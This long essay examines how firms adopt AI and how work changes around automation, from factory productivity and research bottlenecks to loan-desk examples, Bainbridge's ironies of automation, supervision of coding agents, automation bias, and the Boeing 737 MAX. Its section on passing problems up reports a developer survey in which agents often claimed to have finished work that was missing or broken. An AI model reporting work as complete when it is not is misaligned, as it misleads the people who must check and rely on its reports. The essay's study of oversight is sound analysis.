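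A firm built around AI from the start has no old way of working to change. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared American startups of this kind with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller and had flatter hierarchies. Entry-level workers and managers each made up a roughly 15% lower share of their staff, yet investors valued the firms about as highly as the others. Kim and Koning attribute much of this to building AI into what the firm sells rather than adding AI tools to existing ways of working. However, valuations reflect what investors expect, and investors may have been paying extra for any firm associated with AI. The firms also chose their own line of business, so an older company that copied their structure wouldn't necessarily get the same results.

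### Early losses in American factories

Older organisations have the most to rearrange, and in manufacturing this seems to hurt them. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines two surveys of manufacturers, conducted with the US Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021, with nearly a decade of data on business performance. The paper defines AI as machines that can learn about their surroundings and then predict, recommend or decide something, such as a camera system that picks out defective products. The performance data end in 2022, before generative AI had spread.

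Plants that used more AI were initially less productive. A plant one standard deviation higher on McElheran and colleagues' index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. This comparison allows for many differences between plants, but plants that choose to adopt AI may differ in ways the data don't capture. The researchers therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects a plant's productivity only through its adoption of AI. They based it on whether a lack of AI skills had hindered the plant. By this method, the productivity loss was about 44%.

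That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on the skills. McElheran and colleagues think that digitally advanced businesses, which would have adopted AI anyway, lose much less. The method also assumes that the skills have no separate link to productivity, which is hard to be sure of. For instance, plants that report missing skills as an obstacle may have managers who had looked seriously at AI, and those managers might also run their plants better in other ways. The evidence that adopters lost at first is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of loss.

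The data also contain signs of what went wrong. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. Much of the loss in productivity was at older plants, and about half of the loss at those plants was associated with abandoning structured management practices that had worked well. In these practices, of the kind associated with Toyota, a plant holds little stock and relies on its workers to deal with problems as they arise. Some plants seem to have lost a good way of running the factory when they adopted AI to improve one part of it.

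Early adopters later grew faster, on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. Economists call an early dip followed by a later rise a J-curve. But the later figures exclude businesses that closed, including any that lost heavily. The researchers also don't know exactly when each plant adopted AI, and can't say how long the dip lasts.

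Some of the benefit may appear at the firm's other plants. McElheran and colleagues estimate that in firms that used AI somewhere, the plants that didn't use it had 40% higher labour productivity as a result. This estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss and deserves the same caution, but it is a reason to measure the effects across the whole firm.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a similar pattern among the largest listed American companies, with data up to 2025. Firms in the early stages of integrating AI were 1 to 3% less profitable than those that hadn't adopted it, while firms that had embedded it deeply were around 6% more profitable. Adoption had no significant link with revenue per employee. A profitable company can more easily afford to rebuild its processes, so some of the 6% may be a cause of deep adoption rather than a result. Neither study offers a manager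 whose company is in the dip a way to tell whether an investment needs more time or will never pay off.

### Where research gets stuck

Even when automating a step disrupts nothing, it may achieve little because another step is the *bottleneck*, the one whose capacity or quality limits the output of the whole process. Scientific research is a good place to look for this, since AI has reduced the work required in some stages much more than in others.

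Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They conclude that as some stages get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise treats validating AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders. Google and Google DeepMind also took part in the survey, so the two sources aren't independent. A longer list of ideas doesn't harm a scientist's work, provided the best ones still get tested first.

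In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) writes research productivity as the product of four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing and testing. Oettl also says that a bottleneck at any stage holds back the whole pipeline. But if the stages multiply, doubling the ideas doubles the output, however slow the testing is. Untested ideas accumulate only if the slowest stage limits output. Suppose a laboratory generates 100 hypotheses a month and can test 10. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 200, the laboratory still tests 10. The growing backlogs in the survey fit this bottleneck model better than the multiplicative one, though a laboratory with 200 hypotheses may be able to pick a better 10 to test.

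The startup experiment shows a slight sign of the same effect in software. Buteau argues that if AI writes code in minutes, a company has to wait for its customers' opinions instead of its engineers. The treated startups completed more internal tasks, such as building products and financial models, but no more external ones, such as talking to customers or pitching to investors. Ryz Labs, one of the firms these startups had studied, got round the wait for customers by building several versions of a product at once and showing them to users in a single session.

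In AI research, some tasks are much easier to hand over than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the other, the agents would complete both about one time in five, and people would have to step in the rest of the time. But the overall rate had been 23% in March, so the tasks that hold up a project now may not do so for long.

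There is also evidence that automation has sped up AI research as a whole. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation organisation METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. If so, the remaining human steps hadn't cancelled out the gain. But progress may be slower on work where success is harder to define. Outsiders also can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from other changes, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

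*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether a model can decide which experiments are worth running. People who expect human work to become the bottleneck often assume that humans will still have to make this decision. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, kept the same throughout, ran them. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

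Eight tasks are a small sample, and an experiment on a computer is much quicker to repeat than one on living cells. Still, changing only the deciding step helped, because better choices of experiment meant that fewer tests were needed to reach the same result. This shortens the queue for testing even though testing is no faster, whereas using AI to propose more hypotheses lengthens it.

### When one swap is enough

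Suppose 60 applications arrive at the lender's approval desk each day. The staff can check the documents for 60, estimate the risk of 40 and make a final decision on 50, so the desk completes 40. If a computed score replaces the staff's risk estimates, the desk completes 50, and the backlog awaiting a final decision grows by 10 applications a day. If the lender automates only the document checks, the desk still completes 40.

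Automating the risk estimates pays if ten more decisions a day are worth more than the score costs. To get from 50 decisions to 60, the lender must not only buy the score but also reorganise slightly, moving some of the officers who used to estimate risk to the final decision. Automating the document checks won't serve any more applicants, but it could still pay if the lender no longer needs the people who checked the documents, or has other work for them. AT&T's savings were partly of this kind.

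The score could also speed up the final decision directly. If it sorted applications well enough that most needed only a quick look, officers might decide 60 a day without extra staff. But if it referred more borderline cases to them than before, they might decide only 35, and the desk would complete fewer applications than it did without the score.

Some new technologies can be adopted without reorganising the work around them. Feigenbaum and Gross mention washing machines, which replaced laundering by hand without affecting much else, and hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly because they could go on farming as before. Barcode scanners took over entering prices from cashiers, but shops got the full benefit only once they also had stock-keeping software and suppliers had printed codes on their packaging. A shop that judged scanners only by checkout speed would have undervalued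 them. At the approval desk, counting risk estimates per hour would overstate the benefit of automation, because that number rises enormously whether or not more applicants get an answer.

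## What work is left for people?

When a machine takes over part of a job, people usually keep the parts that nobody could automate and take on the new work of directing and checking the machine. This improves some jobs and makes others worse. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the best-known account of how a job can get worse, and it draws on aircraft cockpits and process plants such as chemical works.

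### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who considers people unreliable will try to remove them from the system. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, and the operator gets the rest. Bainbridge calls the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks", because nobody chose them to make a sensible job. At an approval desk, software might decide on salaried applicants with clean records. The officer would handle applicants who have just started a business or are going through a divorce, as well as missing documents and angry phone calls.

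In an automated plant, the operator mostly monitors the machine and takes over when it fails. To take over, the operator has to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from a failing controller may have only seconds. By then something has usually gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual. (Whether operators still have that skill after years of watching is a separate problem.)

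A more basic difficulty with monitoring is that a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. The computer may weigh more factors than a person can follow, so the operator can't check each step in time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the two disagree, it isn't clear which the company should believe. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concludes. She cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's.

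In many kinds of work, people can still check a machine's decisions, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't plan the best route for forty deliveries can still see that a route misses a street. A loan officer who estimates risk less accurately than a scoring model does may know that the applicant's employer closed last week. Bainbridge suggests that where a person must check the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Her argument that such checking is impossible is strongest where the process is fast and the operator has no information that the machine lacks.

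She also argues that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Operators who run a plant all day know its state when trouble starts, while those who step in only when something goes wrong have to work it out first. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

The operators may not want the job that remains. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed plant, but her explanation is plausible. Monitoring is boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and it gives people no chance to maintain the skills that the responsibility requires.

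### Seven roles around an automated step

People can do more around an automated step than monitor it and take over. Most real jobs combine several of these roles:

- *Setting goals.* A person decides what the machine should achieve and what counts as finished. In mid-2026 programmers began writing reusable instructions that give an AI agent a goal, a way to check the result and a rule for when to stop, as Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, describes.
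- *Approving.* The machine waits until a person agrees. Of the 203 software developers whom Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed, 63% require their AI agents to ask or warn them before risky actions.
- *Watching.* The machine carries on unless someone stops it. Some plants have made operators copy down instrument readings to keep them attentive, though Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
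- *Handling exceptions.* The machine deals with ordinary cases and passes on the others. In October 2026 GitHub (2026) released such an arrangement for Copilot, its AI programming assistant. A language model assesses each action that Copilot wants to take, clearly safe ones go ahead, and the rest wait for the user.
- *Taking over.* A person operates the process when the machine can't, as the Toyota's driver did in the traffic experiment near Nashville.
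- *Maintaining the system.* Bainbridge quotes a 1975 paper on electric power networks, which were already highly automated but still needed people to adjust, repair, expand and improve them.
- *Supplying or correcting data.* Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies 500,000 occasions on which people interrupted Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In 32% of them, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction.

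A person who approves the machine's actions is in the loop, while a person who only monitors them is on the loop. Exception handlers are in the loop only for the cases the machine passes to them.

### A day of hard cases

Suppose 100 applications reach a lender's approval desk each day. Eighty are ordinary and take 4 minutes each, and 20 are hard and take 14 minutes each. That makes 320 + 280 = 600 minutes of work, or five hours for each of two officers. Then a machine takes over the ordinary applications.

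| | Before | After, same number of applicants | After, with the officers' day full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications per day | 100 | 100 | 214 |
| Ordinary cases the officers see | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard cases the officers see | 20 | 20 | 43 |
| Officers' total time (minutes) | 600 | 280 | 600 |
| Average time per case (minutes) | 6 | 14 | 14 |

The machine handles 80% of the applications but saves only 53% of the officers' time, because it takes the quick ones. The lender can manage with one officer, or it can find more applicants and keep both officers busy all day with about 43 hard cases.

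If the lender pays by the case, officers who work the same hours as before will lose 57% of their income unless the rate per case rises to 14/6, or about 2.3 times, its old level. A manager who counts cases per hour would think the officers had become less than half as productive. Salaried officers have a good argument for a raise, since every case now needs experience, but a lender that needs only one of its two officers can refuse. Bainbridge describes a different dispute in plants where the job has shrunk to monitoring, in which workers insist on high pay as the last sign of a status that their work no longer justifies.

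The day is also more tiring. Hard cases used to fill 47% of it, and the ordinary ones in between were probably somewhat restful. Software developers report a similar mix of less work and more strain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said AI agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half reported both. They most often gave these ratings to understanding code they hadn't written and keeping track of changes. One developer said that moving from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week". The researchers recruited volunteers and discarded almost two-thirds of the responses, many of them careless or duplicated, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

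Officers who never see an ordinary application may also lose their sense of what is normal. Crowston and Bolici, in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, give the example of computer support specialists, who can learn that a system has changed when people report different kinds of problems. If software answers all the routine questions, the specialists need another way to notice such changes.

Suppose 2% of ordinary borrowers and 15% of hard cases default, and the approval desk approves both equally often. Officers who handle both kinds see about one default in 22 loans. Those who handle only hard cases see one in 7, and might come to think that applicants in general are bad risks. Or they might get so used to irregular paperwork that it no longer bothers them. The lender could guard against both problems by sending each of these officers ten ordinary applications a day, chosen at random.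 That would take 40 minutes and leave time for 40 hard cases instead of 43. It would also give the lender a second opinion on the machine's decisions.

### Where the saved time goes

The lender could also keep both officers and the same number of applicants, and let everyone work less hard. The human-factors researcher David Woods argues that this rarely lasts, because organisations soon use spare capacity to raise the pace and volume of work until people are as stretched as they were before. He calls this the law of stretched systems.

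Filling the spare time with more applications makes the desk more fragile. Suppose a recession raises the share of hard applications from 20% to 30%. The original desk would need 700 minutes a day instead of 600, so the officers would stay a little late. An automated desk that still had 100 applications would need 420 minutes, leaving three hours to spare. But one that had grown to 214 applications would need 900 minutes, five hours more than its officers have. The extra volume earns money in normal times, so the lender may not notice the loss of spare time until the recession comes.

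Evidence from one AI company partly supports Woods. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. For almost every kind of task, they said Claude slightly reduced the time they spent and increased their output by a larger amount. When the engineering department adopted Claude Code, the number of code changes completed per engineer per day rose by 67%.

But more output doesn't necessarily mean that people are stretched. The staff estimated that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. This work included small repairs and convenient tools, and they had wanted to do some of it for years. Elsewhere, users of generative AI have taken part of the time they saved as leisure. Woods's law is therefore better read as a tendency, probably strongest where managers set the volume of work and workers can't refuse it.

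### The economics of passing problems up

Companies separated routine work from exceptions long before they had computers. In 1924 Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, wrote that routine details never reached him and his colleagues: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Garicano (2000) explains in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* why this can be efficient. Learning takes time and effort, and so does finding the person who can solve a particular problem. So it makes sense for most workers to learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to a few specialists.

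In a simple version of the model, each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and a worker with knowledge *z* solves every problem up to difficulty *z*. If all difficulties are equally common, the worker passes up a share 1 − *z*. Say the worker needs one unit of time for each problem, and the specialist needs *h* units for each problem that arrives from below. One specialist can then support

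*n* = 1/(*h* × (1 − *z*))

workers. With *h* = 0.5, a specialist can support 10 workers who solve 80% of their problems, or 20 workers who solve 90%. Halving the exceptions doubles the amount of work that one expert can support.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this model. In the extended model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, and computing power is so plentiful that human time is the limiting resource. The effect on people depends on how much the AI knows and whether it can do the work itself or only give advice.

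| AI in the model | What happens to people's work | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as a routine worker | Some people move from routine work to exceptions | The most knowledgeable gain and the least knowledgeable lose |
| Works alone, knows as much as a specialist | Some people move from exceptions to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable gain |
| Only gives advice | People do the routine work and can ask AI for help | The least knowledgeable gain most |

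When AI can do routine work itself, the least knowledgeable people lose because it competes with them for that work, and because the best specialists move to supporting the AI, so the remaining workers have to take their problems to someone less expert. If AI can only advise, it doesn't compete for routine work, but total output is lower. A government that restricted AI to giving advice would therefore give up output for more equality.

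Ide and Talamàs give some real examples of the first case, though they present them as anecdotal. In a 2022 survey by Litera, a company that sells software to law firms, lawyers who handle mergers reported that AI had taken over document review and let junior lawyers spend more time on clients and legal analysis. In investment banking, however, AI now does tasks that used to involve junior analysts, who as a result have less contact with the senior partners who could have taught them.

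The model assumes that workers recognize when a problem is too hard for them, which AI agents often fail to do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. The specialist then has to check the work that agents report as finished, as well as handle the exceptions. In the example with 10 workers, if checking each finished problem takes 0.1 units of time, the specialist can support fewer than 6 workers.

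Exceptions may also differ from ordinary cases without being harder. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), the same two economists give each problem two difficulties, one for each kind of knowledge needed to solve it. Suppose a loan application requires 0.8 in accounting and 0.7 in local knowledge. An AI system with 0.9 and 0.4 can't solve it, and neither can an officer with 0.5 and 0.8, but together they can. The officer is then a partner with different knowledge, and a diagram that placed either above the other would be misleading.

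### How people direct software agents

The most detailed evidence about these roles comes from programming, where companies can record how people use AI agents that edit files and run commands. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code users had to approve each action unless they had turned on automatic approval.

| | New users | Experienced users |
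|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

(A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction. "New" means fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and about 10 in the second.) Experienced users seem to let the agent run more freely and to interrupt it more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

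That is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users supervise more closely overall. Refusing an action when the agent asks is also an intervention, and the interruption rate doesn't count refusals. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after ten.

The companies have since automated many of the approvals. Users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejecting 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and since August 2026 an automated check has reviewed actions by default on most of the company's plans for individuals and teams. This turns an approver into a handler of exceptions, as GitHub's arrangement does. The gap between 97% and 39% may mean that people read plans more carefully, or just that plans more often need changing. (How well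 people catch dangerous requests is a matter for research on monitoring.)

People have kept more of the work of setting goals than of deciding how to meet them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent typically took about 12 actions after an instruction from an expert in the subject, and about 5 after one from a novice. Novices' sessions ended in a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge.

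Expertise here means knowing the subject, so an accountant who has never written a program can count as an expert when automating accounts. But Claude rated the users' expertise, partly by how precise their instructions were and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. A session that went well might make its user look more expert, which would exaggerate the link between knowledge and success.

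Some programmers give the agent a goal and leave it alone. Macedo examined a public collection of 50 reusable instructions for agents. Thirty-five rely mainly on an automatic test or a fixed rule to decide whether the work is acceptable, 11 rely on an AI model's judgement, and only one relies on a person's. People who publish such instructions presumably choose tasks that can run unattended, so these counts are weak evidence of how often programmers work this way.

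Two people with the same tool can also have different roles. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between the kinds of work for only 2%. 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An employer who introduces an agent therefore only partly decides what job its staff will have, since much depends on how each of them chooses to use it.

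People also may not keep setting the goals. Within Anthropic, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use in the six months before the 2025 survey. By September 2026, the company was reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

### When people prefer the new work

Many people like the work that automation has left them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 72% of developers said that agents made coding more enjoyable. Anthropic's staff estimated that they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Some took on work they used to avoid. One back-end engineer built a complex user interface, and the designers were surprised to learn who had made it. Another had always thought they enjoyed writing code itself, but decided that "I actually just enjoy what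 I get out of writing code".

Not all of their colleagues in Anthropic's 53 interviews were as pleased. Some missed writing code. Others noticed that junior staff now took their questions to Claude, and were sorry to need other people less. The interviewees were describing their own company's product, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

Some of the evidence Bainbridge cites is favorable to automation. A 1979 study of control-room operators linked low stress and good health to processes that were easy to control, whether people or machines controlled them. Operators with more varied activities had a stronger sense of achievement. In another study, pilots who faced an emergency with the aircraft itself planned further ahead when the autopilot was on, probably because they didn't also have to fly by hand. An automatic controller can therefore leave people with a good job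 if it takes over the right tasks.

The engineers at Anthropic largely chose which tasks to hand over. They gave up work that was dull or easy to check, and several said they kept the tasks that excited them. The operators in Bainbridge's plants had to take whatever the designer couldn't automate. Having this choice may explain more of the difference in their attitudes than forty years of improvements in technology. Loan officers who could choose might have the machine handle missing documents and keep a mixture of easy and hard applicants. A lender choosing for them would probably automate the 80 ordinary applications, because those are the easiest to specify.

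## Can people catch the machine's mistakes?

People catch some of a machine's mistakes but miss many. How many they miss depends on what they can see, how much they still have to think for themselves, and how long they have to act. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible, but later experiments have had mixed results. People miss mistakes for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

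### Why people miss mistakes

A person who watches for something that rarely happens gets slower and less reliable at noticing it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) distinguishes this fading of attention from complacency, in which people trust a reliable machine so much that they stop checking it. One of its examples is the 1987 Northwest Airlines crash in Detroit, which only one person on board survived. The crew tried to take off with the flaps and slats in the wrong position. The alarm that should have warned them had failed, and they hadn't checked for themselves.

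People can also watch carefully and still lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what the process is doing and is about to do. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose engine gradually failed over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the crew didn't realise anything was wrong until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. More attention to how the aircraft was flying might not have helped, because the autopilot's corrections masked the symptom.

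Automation bias affects people who are given a recommendation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as over-reliance on a system even when other information contradicts it. A loan officer shows this bias by approving an applicant with a high score even though the file mentions that the applicant has just lost a job. This can happen even when the officer is alert and has plenty of time.

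Finally, someone who notices a mistake and understands it may have too little time to correct it. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres a second, so a driver who needs five seconds to take over travels 150 metres first. Drivers may not realise they need that long. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University simulator study in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. They also recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually.

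### Watching instead of deciding

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on why people struggle to take over from a machine. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. Some decided alone, some received recommendations from an expert system (a program that applies stored rules), and some left the decision to the program, with or without a chance to veto it. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

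Participants who had worked with more automation took longer to decide after the failure. They could still report the basic facts of the situation, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that people had gone from working out decisions to passively receiving them, since people who weren't paying attention should have missed the facts too. The loss was smaller when the program left part of the decision to people. By this reasoning, a loan officer who reads files that software has already scored may remember each applicant's debts without having worked out whether the applicant can afford another.

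Kaber and Endsley then compared ten ways of sharing a task with a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen before the boxes reached a deadline. The students eliminated the most boxes when they planned the strategy and the computer only helped to carry it out, and fewer when the computer also helped to form the strategy. But each trial lasted only ten minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have watched a machine all night.

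### Does more automation make failures worse?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the general claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation is how many functions a machine performs and how far it performs each without a person.

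Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. For each system, it ranked the versions from least to most automated, ranked people's results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the measured result always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
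|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the machine failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the individual studies vary a lot. Nine studies measured performance after a failure. With more automation, performance got worse in five, stayed practically the same in three, and improved in one. Situation awareness rose with automation in two studies, both by Endsley and Kaber, who had done much to establish the expectation that it would fall.

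The effect seemed strongest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Six studies compared systems on either side of that boundary. The correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six studies had measured this. A lender that moves from a risk score to an automated decision to approve or refuse therefore has reason to be careful, but the evidence for a threshold at that point is limited.

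Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, and a designer needs its size. Suppose automating a decision saves a lender $10 per application, but each failure costs an extra $50,000 because officers no longer familiar with the work handle it badly. Automation is worthwhile if the system fails less than once in 5,000 applications. To calculate that threshold, the designer has to estimate the $50,000, and a correlation of −0.34 doesn't help with that.

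Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most of the 18 experiments used students in a laboratory. Four had other participants, and only two of those tested professionals whose expertise closely matched the task. One tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of automation on anything it measured. The other, published by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in 2001, tested airline pilots, who did better with more automation while it worked. But this experiment also gives the lumberjack effect some support. Pilots dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft did better with accurate advice than with no advice, but wrong advice left them worse off than no advice.

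Jamieson and Skraaning tested the effect on experts in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, with different amounts of help from a computer. As the computer did more, the crews' situation awareness rose, their workload didn't fall, and they handled failures no worse.

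Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was in the plant, not the computer. The computer helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve didn't close, so it's hardly surprising that crews with more help coped just as well. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it can't show how any gains in normal operation compare with losses when something fails. With only eight crews in each condition, it could easily have missed a real difference.

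They also dispute the measure of situation awareness. Crews rated how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. When the researchers asked the crews directly about feeling out of the loop, the answers fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these answers little weight because the performance measures showed no such effect.

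The objection about what failed seems decisive on the narrow question. The nuclear study is useful evidence that automated help doesn't make experts worse at handling faults in the plant, but it can't show how they would cope if the help itself were wrong. Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still unclear whether the effect matters in complex workplaces. The meta-analysis alone can't settle that, because its evidence on failures comes almost entirely from students who had practised for a few hours.

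How people use their spare attention may explain some of the variation. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, when the automation failed, people's diagnosis of faults slowed more at a medium level of automation than at a high one. At the high level, the machine had also made the repairs, and people had used the time this saved to examine the faults. An employer who fills that time with other work might get the opposite result.

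*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes an experiment in which people monitored simulated air traffic with both a simple and an advanced aid. The results suggest that the simple aid, which highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, can help when the advanced one fails. But when the highlighting failed too, participants became worse at noticing the failure, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention. A backup therefore helps most if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main system. There is still no study in which experienced staff use an advanced system for months before it makes a serious mistake.

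### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show how a crew can fail to correct a machine without being inattentive or too trusting. The aircraft's MCAS software adjusted the tail to push the nose down when data from a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (Associated Press, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, 2019).

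Boeing had assumed that pilots would catch such a fault. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. They didn't know MCAS existed, and it activated repeatedly. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response had been wrong.

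A crew on the same aircraft had met the same fault the day before and landed safely. They hadn't heard of MCAS either, but a third pilot happened to be travelling in the cockpit. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) credits this pilot with helping the crew to stay calm and work through the problem. After the three had discussed it, the captain switched off the electrical power to the tail's motor. One flight can't prove that the third pilot made the difference, but it does show that the fault was survivable, which may have made the original assumption look reasonable in theory.

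The crews also had to interpret several alerts while the nose kept dropping. The faulty sensor set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, along with warnings about speed and altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the US, examined this in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019). According to Aerospace America, it found that multiple alerts can add to pilots' workload, and that this combination hadn't led the pilots to carry out the right procedure immediately. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all the alerts together. The NTSB also faulted the FAA's guidance, which let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

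Telling pilots about the software was necessary but not enough. Boeing had informed airlines about MCAS before an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Ethiopian investigators found that the crew cut power to the tail's motor but then couldn't turn the tail back by hand while the aircraft was flying very fast. Knowing about the software might have saved the Lion Air crew, but that knowledge came too late in the flight to be of much use to the Ethiopian crew. Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, so even an informed crew had to infer what the software was doing from the aircraft's behaviour.

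### Doctors who see a wrong suggestion

Doctors who check an AI system's suggestions usually have more time than pilots, but they still follow many wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

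| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped radiologists when the system's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced gave the wrong rating to more than half of those scans. When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference, so a hospital that measured accuracy only while its system was working well wouldn't discover which radiologists could rate scans accurately without it.

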